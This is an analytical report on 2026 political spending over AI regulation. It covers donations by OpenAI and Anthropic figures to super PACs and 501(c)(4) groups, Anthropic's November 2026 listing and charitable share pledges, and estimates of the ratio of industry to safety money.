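The total also leaves out gifts to nonprofits. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, does not publish its donors. One of its leaders said the donors included OpenAI employees, according to a news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The true total is therefore higher than $600,000, by an unknown amount.

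### OpenAI's rule against company gifts

OpenAI has much more money than any of its employees, but it has said it won't give to political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Lehane announced this policy in a memo to staff in February 2026, the same week Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. Gold reported for CNN, in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, that Lehane said OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending and thought AI policy should be above party politics.

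The June statement was narrower. OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, had no employee-funded committee, and would be open about any change, but it did not mention 501(c)(4) groups. OpenAI's undated page *Our approach to public policy* has an entry on super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups that promises "transparency and accountability", which OpenAI could provide whether or not it gave to them.

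The rule seems to have held for super PACs. Leading the Future's filings through June 2026 list no gift from OpenAI, and Mission Local reported gifts only from individuals. But Campaign Legal Center named OpenAI among the donors behind Leading the Future's $180 million total. It may have treated the Brockmans' gifts as the company's, or counted a gift from OpenAI to a nonprofit. Such a gift would be compatible with the June statement but not with the February memo.

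It is less certain that OpenAI still follows the half of its February rule that covers nonprofits. In late September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was among the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians on standards for data centers and to prevent bans on building them. Yildirim, who described the report, did not say what kind of legal entity the group was or whether OpenAI had given it money. If the group is a 501(c)(4) and OpenAI is funding it, the company has dropped that half of the rule.

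### Propensity to give when a donor runs the company

Brockman's wealth may even have made him more cautious. With a $30 billion stake, he loses $30 million whenever OpenAI's value falls by 0.1%, which is more than the $25 million gift he withheld. If he thought the controversy might drive away a few important researchers or customers, withholding the gift was cheaper, even if he still agreed with Leading the Future's aims. A larger stake proportionally increases this potential loss, but not the benefit of giving another $25 million to a super PAC that already has money in the bank.

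Employees at an AI company can make that threat credible. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that such workers' talent is hard to replace, which gives them power in the labor market. OpenAI also lost several top executives in the summer of 2026, while it was preparing for an expected stock market listing. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Brockman took a larger part in building a new team to catch up with Anthropic among business customers. A dispute with his staff would have been especially damaging at that time.

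Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future a second $25 million in February 2026, when the Brockmans' second payment was also due. Unlike OpenAI, a venture capital firm does not depend on hundreds of AI researchers who might object to its politics. Two donors are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that executives who run AI companies are less dependable donors than the investors who finance those companies, even when the same boom enriches both. Executives who mainly want to avoid attention could also switch to nonprofits that keep donors secret, in which case their giving would only seem to have stopped.

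Employees' gifts have more room to grow. In August 2026 OpenAI's staff could sell shares in a $7 billion tender offer, according to Hunt (2026), in *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up*. In a tender offer, a company arranges for shareholders to sell at a set price. If the staff sold $7 billion of shares and gave 1% of the proceeds to safety groups, the gifts would total $70 million, almost as much as all the gifts in Leading the Future's filings. The $600,000 they are known to have given by June is less than 0.01% of $7 billion. Their future giving therefore depends less on OpenAI's next valuation than on whether many more of them decide to give, as two or three of their colleagues have.

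## Public First and Anthropic: company and employee money for AI safeguards

Public First Action is the safety side's main political organization. Former House members Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded it in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). They wanted to raise $50 million to counter Leading the Future, which had launched three months earlier. Anthropic has since given Public First Action $40 million, on the condition that none of it be used to influence elections. Anthropic's employees have given several million dollars of their own money to campaigns and super PACs.

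### A nonprofit with three super PACs

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), passes some of its money to three super PACs: Public First, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this arrangement because it hides who pays for the super PACs' advertisements.

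Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $12.9 million in receipts for the three super PACs but $23.3 million in spending. Most of the gap is probably money that the nonprofit sent to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Axios put those transfers at nearly $10 million, and the tracker's $2.9 million total for that committee is too small to include them. With the transfers added, the super PACs had taken in about $23 million. About four-fifths of that, $18.5 million, came from the nonprofit, and the rest came directly from donors whom the filings identify.

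The organizers announce much larger totals. In February 2026, Carson told The New York Times that his group had raised nearly $50 million. When the news site Transformer later asked whether that figure covered the nonprofit or the super PACs, a spokesman did not answer. In June the group announced more than $80 million, including $20 million from the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. Its second $20 million, in July, should have brought the total to at least $100 million. The organizers have not published a later figure.

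| Date | Leading the Future's latest announced total | Public First's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $125 million | Nearly $50 million | 2.5 |
| June 2026 | Over $140 million | Over $80 million | About 1.8 |
| Late July 2026 | Over $140 million | About $100 million (calculated) | 1.4 |

The ratio fell because Leading the Future's donors stopped giving after February while Public First's kept giving. Leading the Future's total still seems to include the $25 million that the Brockmans withheld. Excluding it, the July ratio is about 1.2.

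### The condition on Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million on February 12 and complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups that oppose AI safeguards. Journalists assumed that the money would pay for election campaigns, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

Federal law bars government contractors from making political contributions, and Anthropic was a contractor. Before the gift, a reporter asked Public First whether it would refuse Anthropic's money, and the group would not commit to doing so, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban. Anthropic replied that it had restricted the money from the start so that the nonprofit could not use it to influence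 federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* noted that neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the earlier news reports.

The misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because for two months politicians could believe that a company that was quickly getting richer would defend them against Leading the Future's advertisements.

Anthropic (2026) stated the condition openly when it announced the July gift, and described it more broadly than in April, as covering elections to federal, state and local office. The money can probably still pay for advertisements that name a politician but do not tell anyone how to vote. Public First Action ran one that praised Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, and asked viewers to call and urge him to support AI safeguards.

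The restricted $40 million can also help election campaigns indirectly, by paying for public education and so freeing other donors' money for campaigns. In July, for example, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic's money could legally pay for much of such a project, though the group has not said whether it does.

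Under the tax rules, Anthropic's restricted gifts may also have indirectly allowed Public First Action to spend more on elections. Lawyers usually assume that a 501(c)(4) must keep election work below half of its spending. If the nonprofit raised $60 million from other donors and spent all of it, less than $30 million could go to elections. If it also spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, the limit would rise to just under $50 million, which the other donors' money could cover. The increase is up to $20 million, although the $18.5 million that the nonprofit is known to have sent its super PACs would have been within the lower limit too.

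Even without Anthropic's money, the safety side was not short of election funds in the first half of 2026. By late June, groups that favored safeguards had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million by groups that favored light regulation, according to Transformer data in Fortune (2026). The ratio of light-regulation to safeguard spending was therefore about 0.8, while the ratio for money raised was still well above 1. By mid-October, the safety side's election spending had reached about $50 million, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

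### What Anthropic's employees gave

By October 2026, people who named Anthropic as their employer had given $5.29 million to federal campaigns and committees involved in the dispute over AI, according to the *Anthropic* page of Transformer's election tracker. Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder with ties to effective altruism, but the tracker's figures come from federal filings that anyone can check.

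| Recipients | Amount | Legal limit for each donor |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs | $4.15 million | None |
| Seven candidates' campaigns | $780,000 | $3,500 per candidate and election |
| AnthroPAC | $360,000 | $5,000 a year |

Six people supplied nearly all of the super PAC money and 78% of the $5.29 million total. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First on May 4. Between June 8 and June 22, five other employees gave the same committee about $2.15 million, almost half of it from one member of the technical staff. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, the committee for Alex Bores that an OpenAI employee also contributed to.

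Gifts to candidates came from a wider group. Mission Local counted 45 Anthropic employees who gave to Bores and 34 who gave to Scott Wiener. In *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Transformer also analyzed the hard money alone and found 302 gifts worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. That is more than the tracker's later figure, probably because the tracker includes only races in which AI policy is an issue. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI's employees had made 162 gifts worth just over $300,000.

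A campaign can use hard money for staff and rallies, which a super PAC cannot provide without breaking the rule against coordination. But the median gift from Anthropic's employees was already $3,500, the legal limit for one election, so a rise in Anthropic's value can increase hard money only if more people donate or existing donors give to more candidates.

The same is true of AnthroPAC, a committee that Anthropic set up on April 3, 2026. Unlike a super PAC, it can give directly to candidates. It takes voluntary gifts from employees and plans to support candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It had raised $119,019 when Transformer wrote about hard money in the spring, and by October it had raised three times as much. Some of this money may not serve the safety side, because companies usually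 use such committees to maintain good relations with lawmakers generally.

All these gifts came before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, so the money came from salaries, private share sales or savings. Many employees earn high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and some earn millions. Google has far more employees, and they have been able to sell shares on the stock market since 2004, yet an earlier count by Transformer found that they gave only $274,451 to AI-related races. Google and SpaceX employees gave millions in hard money in 2024, but they spread it over many causes. Being able to sell shares evidently does not by itself make employees give to AI campaigns. Anthropic's staff gave more because more of them cared about the issue, which is a higher propensity to give in the formula for political money.

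Some political money from Anthropic's employees goes to neither side. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). Shultz notes that Brown's turn to Republican causes coincided with Anthropic's efforts to win favor with the Trump administration. If Brown gave the money to improve relations with the government, the gift was closer to ordinary corporate politics than to a campaign for safeguards.

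Federal totals also leave out donations to state campaigns. A dozen Anthropic employees gave about $470,000 to Xavier Becerra's campaign for governor of California (Paviour, *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra in California primary's final weeks*). That is about $39,000 each, close to California's limit on what one person can give a candidate for governor in one election. In Massachusetts, where lawmakers were considering new AI safety rules, Anthropic employees gave over $64,000 (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). If all of this money served AI safety, it would add about 10% to the employees' federal total.

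### Share values, provocation and alarm

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, and most of its employees' large gifts followed in June. The timing suggests that wealth drives giving, though Public First's organizers attribute the $20 million they raised in ten days to a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation.

The order of events in New York fits the organizers' explanation. Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million against Bores before Public First's Democratic super PAC began spending $450,000 to support him in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The five employees gave their $2.15 million in the last weeks before his primary, and Public First passed $3.3 million to the committee supporting him during the same quarter.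 A wish to save Bores before the vote explains the timing of the employees' donations better than greater wealth alone, which would have let them give at any time that year.

Anthropic's own gifts also did not grow with its valuation. The company gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, although its valuation grew about 2.5-fold between the two gifts. A proportional second gift would have been about $51 million. Two gifts are too few to establish a pattern, but the company could easily have afforded more.

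The evidence for provocation has weaknesses too. Fundraisers have good reason to blame the other side, because anger brings in donations. The nonprofit's donors are secret, so the $20 million it raised in ten days may have come from one or two people whose motives are unknown outside the group. And although the election determined when technical employees gave, the size of their gifts probably depended on the boom, since few could afford to give $999,900 to a super PAC if their company had not become extremely valuable.

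AI progress can also lead to donations without making anyone richer. Anthropic cited its model Claude Mythos Preview when it explained its July gift. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system, and Anthropic argued that governments needed time to prepare for such models. If donors give because new models alarm them, safety money could keep growing after a stock market crash, as long as they still had cash.

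Provocation affects the ratio differently, because if each side gives in response to the other, their funds can rise together even when AI share prices do not change. So far, mainly the safety side seems to have responded. Leading the Future's spending brought money to Public First, but Public First's $80 million did not bring Leading the Future any new large gifts. If the industry spent less on attacks, it might therefore face a smaller safety fund, however much Anthropic was worth.

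### Anthropic's place in the ratio

All these comparisons count Anthropic on the safety side, a classification many critics dispute. Citation Needed's page mentions critics who think Anthropic promotes policies that would benefit its business. Leading the Future called Bores a tool of OpenAI's competitor, and his primary rivals repeated the charge, according to Fortune (2026).

The critics argue that regulation costs some companies less than others. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results has less to change under a strict law than its competitors. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can also hire the lawyers and engineers that a new law requires, which a start-up may not be able to afford. At the time of the February gift, Cryptopolitan pointed out that Anthropic's investors have billions of dollars at stake in how governments regulate AI.

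Anthropic answered in February that good regulation would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also said transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare small competitors. In July it went further and asked that governments be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Such a law could block Anthropic's own products, so the request is hard to explain as a way to protect profits.

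Other items on Anthropic's list are easier to explain by commercial interest. The company wants tighter export controls on AI chips, which hold back its Chinese competitors. It also wants action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic would be among the main victims. These policies may well make the world safer, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to support them even if they did not. Its gifts therefore probably serve both its stated aims and its business.

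Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic in "Big AI", its name for a small group of companies, executives and investors with a financial stake in AI rules. The center's total of over $180 million matches the sum of Leading the Future's announced $140 million and Anthropic's $40 million. If the center added those figures, it may have counted the $25 million that the Brockmans never paid. The center describes the money as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates, but Anthropic's condition rules out that purpose.

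The center's grouping still makes sense given its concern that a few wealthy companies and people can drown out ordinary voters, because Anthropic's $40 million gives the company influence whichever law it supports.

The table shows the ratio in late July 2026 under three treatments of Anthropic's company gifts. The announced totals are $115 million for Leading the Future, excluding the Brockmans' withheld gift, and $100 million for Public First. Traceable gifts total $76 million for Leading the Future and about $63 million for Public First. The $63 million is Anthropic's $40 million plus the $23 million that reached the super PACs. That $23 million must have come from other donors because of Anthropic's condition.

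| Treatment of Anthropic's $40 million | Ratio from announced totals | Ratio from traceable gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety money | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Left out, as money that cannot influence elections | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Industry money | 2.6 | 5.0 |

Also counting the employees' gifts as industry money would raise the ratios in the bottom row only to about 2.8 and 6. This is harder to justify, since many of the largest donors do AI safety research and gave their own money. The table leaves out smaller groups such as Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC, whose known funds would change the ratios only slightly.

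Whether Anthropic's growth helps the safety side depends on how its money is classified. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that Anthropic's co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but that promise concerns charity and doesn't settle the company's political budget. Suppose the company gave Public First another $40 million and nothing else changed. On the announced totals, the ratio of industry to safety money would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 if Anthropic's money counts as safety money, and rise from 2.6 to 3.3 if it counts as industry money.

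## Anthropic's stock market listing and the fortunes pledged to charity

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after selling 980 million shares at $83 each for a record $81.3 billion. The listing will let its seven co-founders and thousands of its employees sell shares over the following year. Most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. If AI wealth ever funds the safety side's political spending, it will most likely come from these shareholders. But they have promised much of their stock to charities, which cannot legally pay for election campaigns.

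### The pledged shares

The co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the offer price, so their combined holdings are worth about $140 billion, a little over 9% of the company. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at $37.8 billion, based on a Forbes estimate that each co-founder owned about 1.8%. Since then, the pledge has tripled in value while the company's value has quadrupled. Part of the difference is probably because new shares for investors and staff diluted the co-founders' stakes, and Forbes's estimate may also have been too high.

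The pledge is not binding. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic, in its listing documents, called the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The co-founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of its stock, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The money is meant for nonprofits, communities and research into AI's economic impact, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value. TechCrunch reported that these rises are measured from the offer price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. With that addition, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, more than double its $70 billion value at the offer price.

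If Anthropic keeps its word, none of that growth will reach AI safety donors' political funds. Anthropic promised in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. The promise matters because the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so the rules that keep charities out of elections do not apply to it.

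About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees also pledge shares to charity through a company program. Anthropic adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each share a newer employee pledges. When the stock traded at $95, TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion. The match is about 2.3 times the pledges, which implies that about two-thirds of the shares employees pledged came from longer-serving employees.

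Anthropic pays the match in its own shares, which reduces every other owner's percentage of the company. Part of the cost therefore falls on investors who may have no interest in AI safety, or who prefer lighter regulation. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, described the non-cash expense the company reported to prospective investors.

| Shares | Value at the $83 offer price | Value on December 4, at about $120 | Use in elections |
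|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledged 80% | $112 billion | $162 billion | None if it goes to charity |
| Co-founders' other 20% | $28 billion | $41 billion | Allowed |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $102 billion | None, by company promise |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | $29 billion | None once a charity owns them |
| Company match | $46 billion | $67 billion | None once a charity owns them |

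All these values are on paper and depend on the price of a single stock. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. At that price, Canelakes valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the match at $144 billion. Eleven days later, the three were worth about $198 billion, although nobody had pledged more shares.

### Lock-ups and the 2028 elections

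The listing came about two weeks after the midterm elections of November 3, so money from it could not have paid for any of the campaigns. Most shareholders may not sell until May 17, 2027, 180 days after the prospectus of November 18, or sooner if Anthropic reports its first-quarter results early enough. The co-founders can sell a portion of their shares at around the 180-day mark, but must hold the rest for up to 365 days, until November 18, 2027, or until shortly after the third-quarter results.

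Both dates leave time to give before the federal elections in November 2028. Employees who sell in May 2027 will have almost 18 months, and co-founders who sell when their own lock-up ends will have almost a year. For comparison, Leading the Future's donors made their first gifts more than 14 months before the 2026 vote. But most of Anthropic's outside investors, including any who want light regulation, are also under the 180-day lock-up and will be able to sell at the same time as the employees.

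Charitable money may take longer. Donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts into which many employees put their pledged shares, don't have to pay out anything in a given year. David Callahan, the editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all early on, partly because they are busy. Adam Nash runs Daffy, one of the companies that manage such accounts for Anthropic's staff, so he has a financial reason to be optimistic about giving. He expects younger AI workers to give faster because they already see what the technology is doing, according to the Associated Press.

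### Taxes and the company match

The rules let an employee give much more to charity than to a super PAC from the same shares. An early employee might have $1 million of Anthropic shares that cost almost nothing. If she pledges them under the three-for-one match, charities receive $4 million of stock, nobody pays tax on the gain, and she can deduct her own gift from her taxable income. If she wants to help a super PAC instead, she sells the shares and pays capital gains tax, at top federal and Californian rates that add up to about 37%. That leaves about $630,000 for the super PAC, less than a sixth of what the charities would receive, because her gift isn't matched and the gain is taxed. She also gets no deduction.

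The gap is smaller for a newer employee, whose one-for-one match turns $1 million into $2 million, about three times the political sum. It is also smaller for anyone who has already paid income tax on the shares as part of their salary.

Several members of Congress object to the revenue lost through these tax advantages, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. If Congress removed one of these advantages, charities would probably receive less, and political donations would become cheaper relative to charitable ones.

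A third option is to give shares directly to a 501(c)(4) such as Public First Action. The owner gets no deduction but pays no capital gains tax. The nonprofit can sell the shares and use all the money for lobbying, though it may owe 21% tax on any part it spends on elections. In 2021 the manufacturer Barre Seid gave a conservative nonprofit an entire company this way, worth about $1.6 billion. A co-founder who did the same could say that he had given the shares away as promised, and the public might never learn of the gift.

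### The share for AI safety

Even the money that stays in charity will go to many causes. Coefficient Giving, which is likely to advise many of these donors, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism movement. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends health charities for poor countries, to $1 billion. Employees who let GiveWell choose will mostly fund malaria medicine and bed nets. The Associated Press also found that animal welfare groups and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, were preparing for Anthropic money.

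Any estimate of how much of this money will reach AI policy rests on guesses. The employees' pledges and the match are together worth $66 billion at the offer price. If 30% of that goes to AI safety, a tenth of the safety money funds policy work rather than technical research, and the donors spread their gifts over ten years, policy groups would receive about $200 million a year. If only 10% goes to AI safety and a twentieth of that to policy, they would receive $33 million a year, a sixth as much. Changes in the share price could widen this range.

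The higher figure is more than either Leading the Future or Public First raised for the whole 2026 campaign. None of it could go to a super PAC, and only a little could go to lobbying, because a charity that chooses the standard spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. The rest could pay for research, model laws and public education. This work may influence legislators as much as advertisements do, but it should not be counted in the ratio of political funds.

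Anthropic's staff have so far strongly favored charity over politics. They have pledged about $23 billion to charity and made $5.29 million in known political gifts, or more than $4,000 pledged for every dollar given to politics. The political total excludes gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, but those would have to be enormous to change that conclusion.

### What the co-founders and staff could give to politics

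The co-founders have made no promise about the other 20% of their equity, worth about $28 billion before tax at the offer price. If they gave 1% of it to politics, they would give about $280 million, which is 2.4 times the highest estimate of Leading the Future's 2026 fund ($115 million) and 2.8 times the roughly $100 million that Public First had announced. If all $280 million went to the safety side and nobody else changed their giving, the ratio of industry to safety money would fall from about 1.2 to 0.3.

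The 1% figure is arbitrary, and the co-founders' behavior does not support it. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, or 0.005% of an average co-founder's stake at the offer price. In 2025, Greg Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future an amount equal to about 0.14% of his OpenAI stake. The result depends heavily on which of these rates the co-founders follow.

| Assumption about the seven co-founders | Political money |
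|---|---|
| Each gives the same amount as Amodei gave Public First | $7 million |
| They give 1% of the unpledged fifth after 37% tax | About $176 million |
| They give the Brockmans' 0.14% of their whole stake | About $200 million |
| They give 1% of the unpledged fifth before tax | $280 million |

Amodei made his gift before he could freely sell shares, so the first row may be too low for 2028. The higher rows don't account for the pressures on people who run a company. Brockman canceled his second gift after his own staff objected, and the heads of a listed company must also consider shareholders, customers and the government. A safety fund of $280 million would give the industry's donors a strong reason to start giving again, so the ratio would probably not stay at 0.3.

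In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. If they sold all of it, their political gifts through October were about 0.09% of the proceeds. At that rate, sales of $50 billion after the lock-up would lead to about $44 million in political gifts. That would help the safety side, but it is less than the $50 million that Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future. Employees may have sold less than the limit, since Transformer reported that buyers had trouble finding willing sellers. If so, they gave a higher share of their proceeds than 0.09%.

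### Moskovitz and Tallinn

Some of the safety movement's main donors own Anthropic shares but don't work there. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. They have not named the nonprofit. Some of the stake can fund election spending if the nonprofit is a 501(c)(4), but none of it can if the nonprofit is a charity.

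The couple's other wealth depends less on AI developers. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* put Moskovitz's fortune at $15 billion, and much of it comes from Facebook, now Meta, and the software company Asana. A fall in AI shares would hurt him because Meta also develops AI, but Meta's profits come mainly from advertising. In 2024, he gave $38 million to Future Forward, a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris for president. The gift was not for AI safety, but it shows that he could supply more than a third of a fund the size of Public First's even if his Anthropic stake became worthless.

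The listing could also leave Moskovitz with more to spend on advocacy, if Anthropic's employees take over funding the AI safety research that Coefficient Giving now supports. So far, though, Coefficient Giving seems to be planning for more charity. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is among the earliest funders of AI safety research. US law bars foreigners without permanent residence from funding American election campaigns, so he can use his gains to help the safety side only through research, education and other work outside elections.

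Tallinn's giving has also been tied to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he promised to give at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. In 2024 this came to $42 million, and he gave $51 million. His pledge worked almost exactly like the formula for AI-linked money, but with the price of ether in place of the value of an AI company. A fall in crypto prices could therefore reduce a safety donor's giving during an AI boom.

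### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's charitable wealth is larger than Anthropic's fund, but it is less likely to reach the safety side's political groups. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. If the foundation has kept its shares and received no more, later funding rounds have reduced its stake to about 22%, which would be worth about $275 billion at OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion.

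The foundation announced a first commitment of $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against harms from AI. The AI resilience work overlaps with what safety donors fund, but the foundation is a charity, so its money does not count toward either side's political funds. The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, and its wealth consists of OpenAI shares, so a grant to a group that wanted to halt OpenAI's research would work against the company it controls.

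OpenAI's boom has created a large charitable fortune and, through the Brockmans, a smaller amount of political money for the industry side. Several charitable fortunes have come from Anthropic's boom, along with a small amount of political money for the safety side. At both companies, the money most closely tied to the share price is the hardest to use in elections.

### Shareholders' conflict of interest

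Critics doubt that Anthropic's owners will pay for work that could slow or stop the company. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer wrote that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders also want a halt, would probably receive little of the new money, while groups that test Anthropic's models or write rules it can accept would get more.

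A charitable pledge does not remove this conflict. Suppose a strict law cut Anthropic's value in half. A co-founder with a $20 billion stake would lose $2 billion he meant to keep and $8 billion he meant to give to charity. An unselfish donor might resist the law for the charities' sake and sincerely believe he was being impartial.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has argued for measures that help companies reduce risks without slowing down. He may be right that companies will adopt such measures more readily. But this kind of safety work also costs shareholders the least, and his argument is not evidence of which consideration matters more to donors.

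The best reply is that employees have already given to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whose laws impose duties on Anthropic as well as on its competitors. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone also has little reason to protect a fortune if doing so makes that more likely. Once the lock-up ends, shareholders can also sell and put their money elsewhere, which would weaken the conflict of interest but would not change their friendships or their faith in the company's strategy.

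The laws that Bores and Wiener wrote let AI companies keep building more powerful models, so donations to them do not show that employees would pay for a halt. The disagreement over a halt became public in 2026, when more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed and demanded a ban on using AI systems to build still more powerful ones. One protester was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan, "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." Anthropic replied that it was making other companies compete on safety by showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed.

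The quarrel is stronger evidence about the company than about its shareholders because, as Coxon's case shows, people who leave over safety may keep their shares, and no employer can then object to their gifts. A few wealthy former employees could fund a campaign for a halt, which current staff would avoid doing. But most of the stock belongs to people who have not left, and their past gifts suggest that moderates on the safety side will benefit most. The ratio could therefore fall steeply while groups that want a halt still have little money.

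Some groups also turn such money away. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, accepts money from large developers. Opponents may describe groups that take a lot of such money as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders, which would make each dollar less useful in politics.

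### Gifts to Democrats and Republicans

Conservative news outlets have presented Anthropic's newly rich owners as future Democratic donors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* cited gifts to Democrats of more than $214,000 from Amodei and more than $20 million from Reed Hastings, a Netflix co-founder who sits on Anthropic's board. But Hastings made his fortune at Netflix and gave most of the $20 million before he joined the board in May 2025. His gifts are evidence that Anthropic attracted people who already gave to Democrats, but only weak evidence on whether its shares create new donors.

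The employees' own gifts in the 2026 campaign leaned the same way. All seven candidates on Transformer's list of recipients were Democrats. Bores received $263,000, Wiener $202,000 and Manny Rutinel, who ran for Congress in Colorado, $192,000. Employees gave almost equal amounts to Public First's party committees, with $105,000 going to the Republican one and $100,000 to the Democratic one. Most of their super PAC money went to Public First itself, which is bipartisan.

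Tom Brown, the co-founder who gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC, has moved furthest from the Democrats. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found only three earlier federal donations by Brown, including $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016 and $2,900 to a Democrat whom wealthy effective altruists supported in 2022. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving the maximum allowed by law to Republican candidates in April 2026, while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. After the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one co-founder would also donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children.

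The gifts to Democrats carry a risk for the safety side. If Republicans come to see all money from Anthropic's shareholders as Democratic, Public First will find it harder to recruit the Republican legislators whose votes a federal safety law would need.

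## Elon Musk, Meta and the largest technology companies

Elon Musk gave $158 million to a super PAC that received $250,000 from Anthropic's Tom Brown in the same year. Musk's company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, but his gifts went to neither of the two AI super PAC networks. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has set up its own super PACs, and the largest technology companies together spend tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbyists. If all this money is counted as industry money, the ratio of industry to safety money rises from about 1.2 to more than 7. But much of it does not depend on the value of AI shares, and some may have little to do with AI policy.

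### Musk's gifts to Republican groups

Musk gave at least $276 million between July and mid-October 2026 to help Republicans keep control of Congress, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). By Sledge's count, the networks of Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, less than a fifth as much.

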